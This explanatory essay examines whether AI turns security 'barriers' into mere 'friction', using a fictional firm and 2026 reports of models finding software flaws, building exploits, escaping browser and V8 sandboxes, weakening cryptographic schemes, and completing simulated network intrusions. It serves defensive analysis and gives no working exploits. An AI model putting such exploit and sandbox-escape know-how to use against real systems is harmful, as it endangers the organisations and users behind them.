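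The label is defensible because more guessing achieves little and the intruder has to find a different kind of flaw. But if a model can find that flaw with little effort, the barrier only adds one more search. The barrier also protects only the components it covers. Attackers rely on components that stay at predictable addresses, so Microsoft offers a setting that forces older Windows components to load at different addresses.

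Carlini and colleagues' other example is W^X, a rule that a program can never run instructions from memory it can also write to. A barrier like this blocks one route to an attacker's goal but may leave others open. An intruder may be able to succeed without breaking the rule by rearranging instructions that are already in the program.

Mythos Preview did worse when attacking from outside the machine. It found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's defence in depth but don't identify which measures were responsible, so barriers, friction or both may have stopped it. The result also covers only one model, as it was in April 2026.

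### When a sandbox is only friction

A sandbox is designed to be a barrier that limits the program inside to what the rules permit, no matter how many times the program tries to do more. But the sandbox is itself software, often a lot of it, and it relies on the operating system underneath.

Cloud companies use virtual machines, a strong form of sandbox, to keep customers apart on shared computers. Carlini and colleagues found a flaw in the software that runs one such virtual machine, even though its makers had used a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. These languages let programmers suspend the protection where code must deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working escape, though it did escape the sandboxes in some web browsers.

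How hard a sandbox is to escape depends on how many usable flaws its code contains and how much effort it takes to find them. If the exposed code is short and experts have checked it thoroughly, the sandbox may be close to a true barrier. If the code is large and changes every month, much of the sandbox's protection probably comes from how tedious the code is for a person to read, and tedium doesn't limit a model.

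A layer's strength also depends on maintenance. Microsoft decides whether to issue a fix for a Windows flaw by asking whether the flaw violates the intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. A boundary in this sense is partly a commitment to repair flaws. Marlow's sandbox was no longer much of a barrier once the firm fell behind on its patches.

### Codes, keys and gaps

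Many firms ask for a one-time code as well as a password. Guessing the code is very unlikely to work if the site allows only a few tries, since five guesses at a six-digit code have a five-in-a-million chance of success. But a user can give the code to anyone, and a fake login page can pass it to the real site before it expires.

Suppose a persuasive message fools one clerk in fifty. An intruder who writes to one clerk has a 2% chance of getting a code. If AI makes it practical to write a personal message to each of Marlow's two hundred staff, the chance of fooling at least one is about 98%, assuming they decide independently.

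A phishing-resistant login key doesn't depend on the clerk spotting the fake. The key is a secret stored in a phone or a small device, and the clerk never sees it. At each login, the site sends a fresh challenge, and the device signs a reply tied to the address the browser is actually visiting. The real site rejects a reply made for the fake address, so an attacker gains nothing by sending two hundred persuasive messages instead of one.

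The intruder can still try to get around the key. If the help desk restores accounts by phone for clerks who lose their keys, the intruder can call and pose as a clerk. The site's software may also be faulty. Carlini and colleagues report flaws in web applications that let an attacker log in without the password or the code.

Physical separation removes the remote attacker's route entirely if nothing crosses the gap. In working organisations things do cross it, because engineers bring in laptops and software needs updates. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached its isolated target on a removable drive. Attackers then target people and suppliers, and AI may help persuade them but can't physically carry a drive across the gap. Separation is also inconvenient, and it isn't an option for Marlow's portal, which is useful because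 people can reach it over a network.

### Can encryption give way?

Strictly speaking, encryption is also friction, because an attacker can always try every key. But a 128-bit key, a common length, has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. If AI made the search a thousand times faster, it would still take about 11 billion years, so in practice encryption is a barrier to an attacker who tries every key.

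Attackers do better by stealing a key or exploiting a mistake in the encryption program. Carlini and colleagues report weaknesses in the most widely used encryption libraries, the shared code that other programs use. Such weaknesses can let an attacker read protected messages or forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The reported weaknesses came from programming oversights rather than flaws in the underlying mathematics, so patches can fix them.

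It is harder to be sure that the mathematics will hold. Public-key encryption, which lets two strangers set up a secure connection, depends on problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly, but there is no proof that a quick method doesn't exist. A person or an AI system might find one, which would make the encryption easier to break.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks on cryptographic methods, both found with Mythos Preview. One works on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with some of the repeated scrambling steps removed. The other weakens HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate in NIST's search for signatures that would withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who signed a message and that nobody has altered it. Neither attack affected any system in use.

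The attack on HAWK halved its effective key strength, according to CyberScoop. Each extra bit of strength doubles the work of an attack, so a scheme built to need 2¹²⁸ steps would need only 2⁶⁴. The billion computers above would finish in 18 seconds if each step took as long as testing one key. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that doubling the key size would restore the strength but remove much of HAWK's appeal, and that its designers withdrew it.

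The attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at list prices, and Willison (2026) notes that people intervened mainly to prompt it to continue. Spending the same amount on testing keys would have achieved nothing, but the model found a method that weakens every system using the scheme at once.

### The lattice results of November 2026

A lattice is a regular grid of points, which in cryptography has hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, appear to be very hard even for quantum computers. NIST's main post-quantum standards depend on such problems. They are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

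Both use *structured* lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes them more efficient but might also help an attacker. Months before Anthropic's results, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would still recommend ideal lattices, a closely related structured kind, as a foundation for security.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time. If n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the work grows as

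n^(O(log n))

where O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n. In the simplest case, n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by about 130,000. With exponential growth of 2ⁿ, the same doubling would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶. Making n larger therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

This formula describes how the required computation grows, but it doesn't give the amount needed at the sizes in use. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way. Older attacks need vastly less computation but are still far beyond practical reach.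 The slower growth also doesn't apply to how the two standards scale, because they gain strength by adding components while n stays at 256.

Neither standard is broken. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised organisations already using either standard to do nothing for now, because making a mistake while rushing to change keys was the greater danger.

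CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but leaves open whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Other recent work has produced attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. CIRG traces these attacks to OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems must take to solve.

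The panel recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because quantum computers could break the older systems in use today with far fewer resources. It also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which one scheme can be replaced quickly. Combining schemes creates layers within the encryption itself, because a discovery about lattices that defeats one scheme may not help an attacker break the other.

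Anthropic's search also made some barriers look stronger. It found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence for the unstructured systems. In the earlier formula, a serious search that fails lowers the chance that the assumption is false. The size of that reduction depends on how hard the search was, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent.

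NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their planned move to those standards, starting with high-risk systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST named no algorithms and appeared to address only the published lattice work.

On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They said this posed no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not identify the affected systems. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption on the web, are probably broken or much weaker than expected, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA are fine.

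Valsorda is drawing an inference from indirect signs, and the experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. These views are closer than they sound, because cryptographers call a scheme broken when an attack beats its intended strength, even if the attack is impractical. The public evidence doesn't show how much this barrier has changed.

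If encryption fails, attackers may be able to read old messages as well as new ones. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If someone has recorded Marlow's contracts in transit, switching to a better cipher next year won't protect those copies.

### When friction buys enough time

Friction is still useful if the remaining delay gives defenders time to respond or deters criminals. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, gives the example of chip-and-PIN cards, which made fraud in shops more expensive and, together with other changes, made the old methods less profitable. But the chip is only partly friction. It is closer to a barrier because it answers each new challenge using a secret that it never reveals, whereas a thief can easily copy a magnetic stripe.

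Delaying an attacker helps only if the delay is longer than the defender's response time. Marlow's intruder spent four days, or 96 hours, searching for the open passage, and the technician saw the alert six hours late. A search ten times as fast would take nearly ten hours, which still leaves the technician time to see the alert, but one a hundred times as fast would take less than an hour. Friction can therefore still work after losing nine-tenths of the delay it causes, then become useless after the next improvement. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) makes the related point that our systems are designed for "more human paces of cognition", and a system that relies on a technician who starts work at eight is one example.

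Marlow had no warning during the four days of searching, because its alarm reacted only to the mass copying that followed. An alarm on refused connections might have given the firm several days' warning.

Protective measures that add friction for attackers can also slow machines down, interrupt staff and break things that used to work. If AI removes most of a measure's effect on attackers, honest users still face these problems, and "it makes attacks harder" is no longer a good enough reason to keep the measure.

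Friction is most likely to survive where the defender controls how fast an attacker can go. If Marlow's login page locks an account for fifteen minutes after every five wrong passwords, 10,000 guesses at one account take about three weeks, whether a person or an AI system makes them. An intruder who will accept any account can spread those guesses over two hundred accounts and finish in two and a half hours, so the lock protects a single clerk's account better than the firm as a whole. A rule that a second person must approve every large data transfer has a similar advantage, because faster attack software doesn't make that person answer sooner.

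## How well AI finds software flaws

The fourth premise of the argument is that AI lowers the cost of finding flaws and combining them. Far more has been published about finding flaws than about combining them. Programmers have used automated tools to look for flaws since the late 1980s, so the important question is how much language models add to the tools that attackers and defenders already had.

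### From random input to reading code

In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, asked students to feed random characters to common Unix programs. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or froze. The technique became known as *fuzzing*. Modern fuzzers track which inputs reach new parts of a program and try variations on those. Carlini and colleagues, in their assessment of Mythos Preview, recall early fears that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. Fuzzers did help attackers do this, but they are now an essential defensive tool, especially for open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

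Fuzzing is bad at finding flaws that only an unlikely input triggers. Suppose a program fails only when one 32-bit number in a file has a particular value. A random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right, so a fuzzer making a thousand guesses a second would take about 50 days on average to find it. A person reading the code might spot the problem in a minute.

It also misses flaws that don't cause a crash. Suppose clerks at Marlow should be able to open delivery notes only from their own depot. The portal's search page checks this, but the programmer who wrote the download page forgot to include the check. Clerks can therefore download notes they shouldn't see without causing a crash. Nobody can recognise this as a flaw without knowing what the portal is supposed to do.

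In 2016, seven computer systems found, exploited and repaired software flaws without language models or human help. They were competing in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with a mathematical analysis of which inputs would reach a given piece of code. But the organisers had written the flawed programs specially for the contest, to run on a much simplified operating system. Mayhem then competed against human teams and finished last.

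Google's Big Sleep, a joint project of its security researchers and its AI laboratory DeepMind, used a language model to look for flaws in ordinary software. In 2024 Big Sleep found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a database program included in most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed the error before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then tried fuzzing, which did not find the same error in 150 hours of processor time. By August 2025 Google had announced 20 flaws found by Big Sleep.

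Language models add some ability to work out what code is meant to do and compare that with what it does. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a login function. Mythos Preview can tell that the function is meant to admit only authorised users, so it can recognise a way around it as a flaw even though nothing crashes. TechRadar reports that Google has similarly observed that a model can connect an exception written into a program with the security rule it affects. Skilled people have always searched this way, but they are scarce and work slowly.

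### The price of a finding

The April 2026 assessment reported that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues gave copies of the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked them to find vulnerabilities. The copies could run the program to test suspected flaws. Another copy filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial, and hired specialists checked reports of the most severe flaws before Anthropic sent them to the people who maintain the software.

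A thousand attempts to find flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The attempt that found it cost under $50, but the total is the fairer measure of cost because nobody could have known in advance which attempt would succeed. Several hundred attempts on FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, cost about $10,000. They found a flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years, although Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical because they think it would be hard to exploit.

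These prices can go into the formula from Pesoli and colleagues for the cost of a confirmed flaw. In the earlier example, where only one report in twenty was genuine, that cost was $2,200. If the OpenBSD search produced 40 findings, all genuine, and a person spent an hour checking each at $100 an hour, each confirmed flaw would cost about $600. Each report would cost $500 to generate, fifty times as much as in the earlier example, but a confirmed flaw would cost less because nobody would spend time on false reports.

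Assuming that every report is genuine is realistic for some kinds of flaw. When a program misuses memory, a standard testing tool can detect it, so the model can discard its own mistakes. Carlini and colleagues had not encountered a false report in FFmpeg, and all 112 reports they sent to Firefox's developers from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. Mythos Preview also found many flaws such as login checks that admit the wrong person, including some that let strangers make themselves administrators. No comparable tool can detect these flaws, so somebody has to judge what the program should have done.

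The overall severity of the findings is harder to judge. Anthropic believed it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Specialists working for the company had reviewed 198 reports by then, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. But Anthropic had sent them the reports that looked most severe, so the 198 are probably not representative of the thousands. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, so outsiders could check very little.

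Carlini and colleagues also compared models on about a thousand open-source projects, running each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest kind and about 100 of the next mildest. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of these two kinds, more than twice as many as either. Over nine in ten runs still produced no crash. That failure rate matters little to an attacker who can pay for 7,000 runs, but one who can pay for only ten might well find nothing.

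### The 271 Firefox defects

Mozilla's results are a better test than Anthropic's own because Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had to fix what the models found. Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a later account by Mozilla, rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary actions, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity flaw, while a moderate one requires the victim to do something unusual and complicated. Mozilla's system tested suspected flaws by building and running cases to reproduce them, so there seems little reason to doubt that the defects were real. More than a hundred people contributed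 code to the whole effort, and Mozilla did not say what the search cost.

In 2025 Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423: the 271, 111 others that its own staff found by various means, and 41 that outsiders reported. Mozilla credits the increase partly to better models and partly to its own system for directing them and filtering their results, which it adjusted extensively with the engineers who received the reports. An attacker who gets the same model doesn't automatically get that system, though Mozilla also says that simple instructions are enough to start finding bugs.

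The Next Web reports in *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* that Mozilla saw no bug among the 271 that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model found the sort of flaw that experts already knew how to find, but far more of them than experts had found in the same time. This fits the argument that AI makes flaws less work to find.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues in a passage quoted by the blogger Nick R.J. that attackers benefit when people can find bugs that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months of expensive labour looking for just one. If machines can find all the bugs cheaply, that advantage shrinks. This is persuasive for Firefox, which has the staff to fix 423 bugs in a month, but less so for a small company's old invoicing program, where an attacker may be the first person to run the search. Mozilla also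 wrote that it had not yet found all the bugs in Firefox.

### A thousand Linux fixes in a month

Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in remarks for 3 November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. He used the Linux kernel as an example. The project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

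The number is plausible. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the count of vulnerabilities per release stayed around 500 for a long time, then jumped to roughly 1,200 with version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 with version 7.2. New versions come out every nine or ten weeks, so that is already about 900 a month.

Kernel maintainers review the fixes, so the figure reflects real changes to the code. In Martin's report, Horne doesn't say how many of the thousand were serious or what finding them cost. The best available indication of severity comes from Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), which quotes the technology site Phoronix. Most of the new flaws were lower priority, and many were in old or obscure drivers, the code that operates particular hardware.

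TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also recently helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities across open-source projects, including the kernel. If several companies' models can do this, restricting one of them gives defenders less time.

### Google's comparison of AI-found flaws with the rest

Tests like these show what a model can find when experts use it on a program of their choice. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, looked instead at public records. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) uses data on disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026. The basic unit is a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

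*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. AI can't explain all of the long-term growth. Yearly submissions to NIST's vulnerability database had already grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to US government figures cited in *Google* (Greig, 2026).

Google also divided the 2026 flaws into those it judged "likely" to be AI discoveries and the rest. Google assigned the risk ratings, and the high-risk figures come from SecurityLab's *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (2026), a Russian report on the study. One column adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

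| | Likely found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

The AI-found flaws were almost twice as likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own instructions on the target from somewhere else and is often the most useful thing an attacker can get from a flaw. But they were hardly more likely to be high risk. According to Greig, Google considers a flaw high risk if attackers can exploit it reliably, usually on a wide scale, without overcoming any major obstacle. So the AI-found flaws were more serious than average mainly because fewer of them were trivial.

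The grouping is uncertain. CVE records have no standard field for recording that AI found a flaw, and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. Google therefore warns that public data undercounts AI discoveries. Some of them must be counted in the "other" column. Researchers may also be more likely to credit an AI system when it finds something impressive, which would make the AI group look more dangerous than it is.

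Google thinks much of the difference comes from where people point the tools. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, explains that researchers tend to aim AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly. Flaws in that kind of code are more likely to be serious, whoever finds them. Testing whether AI is better than people at finding dangerous flaws would require giving both the same code and comparing the results, which Google's study was not designed to do. The study does show that AI-found flaws in the public record are not mostly trivial.

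### False, duplicate and unreachable

Until early 2026, people usually complained that AI bug reports were wrong. Models could convincingly describe a flaw in seconds, and a volunteer might need hours to find that it didn't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because of the bad ones, according to *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*. Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 on Firefox and found that false alarms made them impractical on a large scale.

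The reports then improved suddenly. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, as saying in April that "the world switched" about a month earlier, and that open-source projects were now receiving AI reports that were good and real. Kroah-Hartman had been amused by the earlier reports, so he was not already an enthusiast. Mozilla describes the same change over a few months.

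Good reports caused a different problem, duplication. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, often on the same day, and maintainers spent their time forwarding messages and explaining that the bug had already been fixed. A real bug is also not necessarily a security problem. Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, puts "security" in quotation marks when describing the flood of reports about the kernel's networking code.

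If five honest researchers find the same flaw on the same day, an attacker with the same tools could probably find it too. A newly discovered flaw is therefore less likely to stay secret than it used to be. That makes it riskier for a defender to delay a fix. It also makes it riskier for an attacker to save the flaw for later, because somebody else may soon report it.

Even after maintainers remove false and duplicate reports, the total depends on how a project counts bugs. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, so the three group entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. The kernel project assigns CVEs much more freely. SecurityLab reports that about 5,000 CVEs from January to August 2026 mentioned the Linux kernel, and that Google did not see attackers use any of them as a zero-day. Comparing the two projects by CVEs alone would therefore greatly understate the number of flaws in Firefox.

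Many real flaws are also in code that an attacker can't reach. The kernel includes drivers for thousands of devices, and a server like Marlow's uses a small fraction of them. A flaw in the driver for a device the firm doesn't own usually won't affect the firm, though it may matter a great deal to a factory that owns the device.

Other layers of defence contain some of the remaining flaws. Firefox handles each website's content in a sandbox, so a single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser. An attacker who gains remote code execution may still be confined to the sandbox. For some of its published reports, Mozilla let the model assume that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed part. The flaws in those reports are useful only to an attacker who has another flaw to combine with them. Mozilla also rates bugs cautiously, usually by how the program fails, and generally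 doesn't try to build an exploit.

Some of the model's attempts failed because of earlier defensive work. Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering shared objects in the browser's privileged part. Mozilla responded by changing the design to lock those objects by default, rather than repairing each case. It later found in its logs that the model had tried the same approach many times and failed. A count of discovered flaws misses this kind of success because it doesn't include flaws that a better design has prevented.

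Google observed attackers exploiting only about one in 431 (0.23%) of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Markovic. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that high-risk disclosures grew from 131 in January to 350 in August, but still made up only 3% of the total. For a defender, the worrying part of this monthly increase is the 219 additional high-risk flaws, and most of the other 5,500 or so are routine maintenance. An attacker also needs a working exploit, and Epoch AI points out that producing one is a separate capability from finding the flaw.

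### Searching without the source code

OpenBSD, FFmpeg, Firefox and Linux are all open source, so attackers can read the same code as defenders. For these programs, a published cost is therefore a fair guide to what an attacker with the same model would pay.

Closed-source programs are a harder test. Mythos Preview found flaws in them, including ways to crash servers remotely, by working from reconstructed source code. None of these flaws was both public and patched at the time, and Carlini and colleagues give no success rate or cost for the work. Their results show that a model can search for flaws without the original source code, but not how much more this costs. It probably does cost more, because the reconstruction is an extra step and can contain mistakes.

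Attackers can often avoid the extra work of finding flaws without source code, because closed programs tend to contain open-source parts. If Marlow's custom portal uses an open-source library to read scanned images, an intruder can study the library's code on their own computer without seeing the portal's.

When software runs only on its owner's machines, an attacker has no copy to take apart and must send requests to the real service, where the owner can limit them and watch for unusual activity. The owner's engineers, however, can read the code and search it for flaws as often as they like.

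Configuration gives defenders a similar advantage. Marlow's forgotten passage was in the firm's settings, so reading source code would not have revealed it, but the firm could have given its firewall rules to a model and asked which ones no longer had a purpose. The British government has run a broader search of its own networks. Martin reports that Project DROMOS, which officials planned as a four-week pilot of advanced AI models, went on to run in live government systems and found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. Someone still has to check them. But the government could search from the inside, with permission and without worrying about alarms, whereas an intruder has to get in first.

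## How well AI joins flaws into complete attacks

An attacker gains little from a flaw they can't use, and one usable flaw is rarely enough to get through several layers of defence. The fourth premise therefore also requires AI to make it cheaper to turn flaws into exploits and to join those exploits into an attack chain. Researchers test exploit-building on single programs and attack chains on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. Models improved greatly at both during 2026, but most tests gave the attacker advantages that a real intruder wouldn't have.

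### From a flaw to control of a program

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws that Google had already patched in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model received the unpatched program, a short description and the patch, so it didn't have to find the flaw. It had to build an exploit while V8's normal protections were on.

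Software graded each attempt on five levels, from running the faulty code up to *code execution*, which means making the program run the attacker's own choice of instructions. Partway up the scale, the exploit has to get past V8's internal sandbox, which separates the memory a web page uses from the rest of the program. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and a level counted if any attempt reached it. The table gives the number of flaws out of 41. The best public model differs from row to row.

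| Level reached | Mythos Preview | Best of eight public models |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 16 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Achieved code execution | 18 | 0 |

Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the software reminded models to keep working or to wrap up. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 flaws in that version. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded on 21 different flaws across both versions. One public model, GPT-5.5, achieved code execution on one flaw when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool.

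The sandbox stopped the eight public models almost completely. Lee and Brumley doubt that a bigger budget would have changed this, because most of the stalled attempts had not used up the budget they had. So the sandbox worked like a hard barrier against those models. But a better model escaped the sandbox on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained some control inside.

Each attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so the 123 attempts in the main test cost about $25,000. That is about $1,400 for each flaw that the model fully exploited, including the cost of failed attempts. This is cheap compared with the $10,000 that Google offers to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw like these.

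One exploit is directly relevant to the idea that tedium protects software. Lee and another specialist had privately discussed a plan to exploit a flaw but dismissed the plan as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview carried out the same plan with no published account to copy. Its exploit worked almost every time, while the public exploits for that flaw depended on luck. This reliability is valuable because an attacker may get only one chance against a real target.

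Newer models have scored higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released later in 2026, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work.

The 41 flaws were old and public, so the models might have learned about them in training. OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws dated June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI allowed it longer attempts. Prior knowledge may not explain the whole drop, because the second test also used official releases of Chrome, and some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution at all. But 39% is probably the better guide to what an attacker could do with a newly patched flaw, the kind that firms like Marlow have not yet fixed.

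Even a perfect score leaves work for the attacker. Cheng and colleagues compare code execution in V8 to taking over one browser tab, so an intruder who wants the whole computer must get past another layer. Lee and Brumley didn't test whether the exploits would work on other versions of the program or whether security software would catch them.

### What the protections stopped

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 898 flaws, of which 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn it into an exploit. The researchers switched off several standard protections by default, including random placement in memory and V8's sandbox, which made the task easier than a real attack.

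Under these conditions, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Claude Opus 4.6, released only months before Mythos Preview, succeeded on 15. These totals count only exploits that used the intended flaw. When Wang and colleagues included break-ins through other flaws, the totals rose to 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. Often the model had found a more useful flaw near the one it was analysing. This supports the premise that every layer has flaws, and it means repairing one flaw may not protect the code around it.

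Wang and colleagues then took the tasks that each model had solved and ran them again with the protections on.

| Model | Solved with protections off | Solved again with protections on | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 83% |
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 71% |

This test bears more directly on layered defence than any other published test on a single program. The protections were still well worth having because they stopped most exploits from every model, but they stopped a smaller share of those from better models. A layer's failure rate therefore depends on the attacker's ability, and a firm that measured it against last year's attackers would overestimate its safety.

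How well each set of protections worked also depended on the model. With the protections on, Mythos Preview's successful exploits fell from 38 to 17 in V8 and from 12 to 3 in the kernel. GPT-5.5's fell from 27 to 3 in V8 and from 22 to 8 in the kernel. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a layer can be strong against one model and weak against another of similar overall ability.

The table probably overstates how well the protections worked. Models are inconsistent, so some exploits would have failed on the second attempt even without the protections. Wang and colleagues also repeated only the solved tasks, so the results leave out any task that a model failed with protections off but might have solved with them on.

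In the same test, GPT-5.5 cost about $35 a task, or $31,000 for all 898. It succeeded on 120, so each exploit cost roughly $260, compared with about $420 for GPT-5.4 and about $1,300 for Opus 4.6. With protections on, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of those tasks again. As a rough estimate, if it had solved no others and the full set had cost the same, each exploit would have cost nearly $1,500. The protections therefore made an exploit about six times as expensive, which is useful, but going from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5 cut the cost to about a fifth.

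Results also depend heavily on which flaws the testers choose. With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym. ExploitBench gave it three attempts at each flaw, along with the patch, and Astra later showed that every flaw in the set was exploitable. ExploitGym gave it one attempt at each flaw, and some flaws in that set may be impossible to exploit.

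OpenAI also reports a higher ExploitGym score for GPT-6 Astra, 42.4%, with the time limit removed. This overall figure doesn't separate results with protections on from results with them off, so it doesn't update the most useful part of the test.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

An exploit gets an attacker past one layer. To reach Marlow's customer accounts, an intruder also had to work out what was on the network, find an open route and move from one machine to another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds cyber ranges to measure whether models can do all of this without human help.

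Its range *The Last Ones* simulates an attack on a small company's network in 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 runs. On average it completed 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

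A small change in reliability can produce a jump like the one from three runs to six. Suppose that every step has the same chance of working and that one failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is then

(chance of success per step)³²

| Chance of success per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

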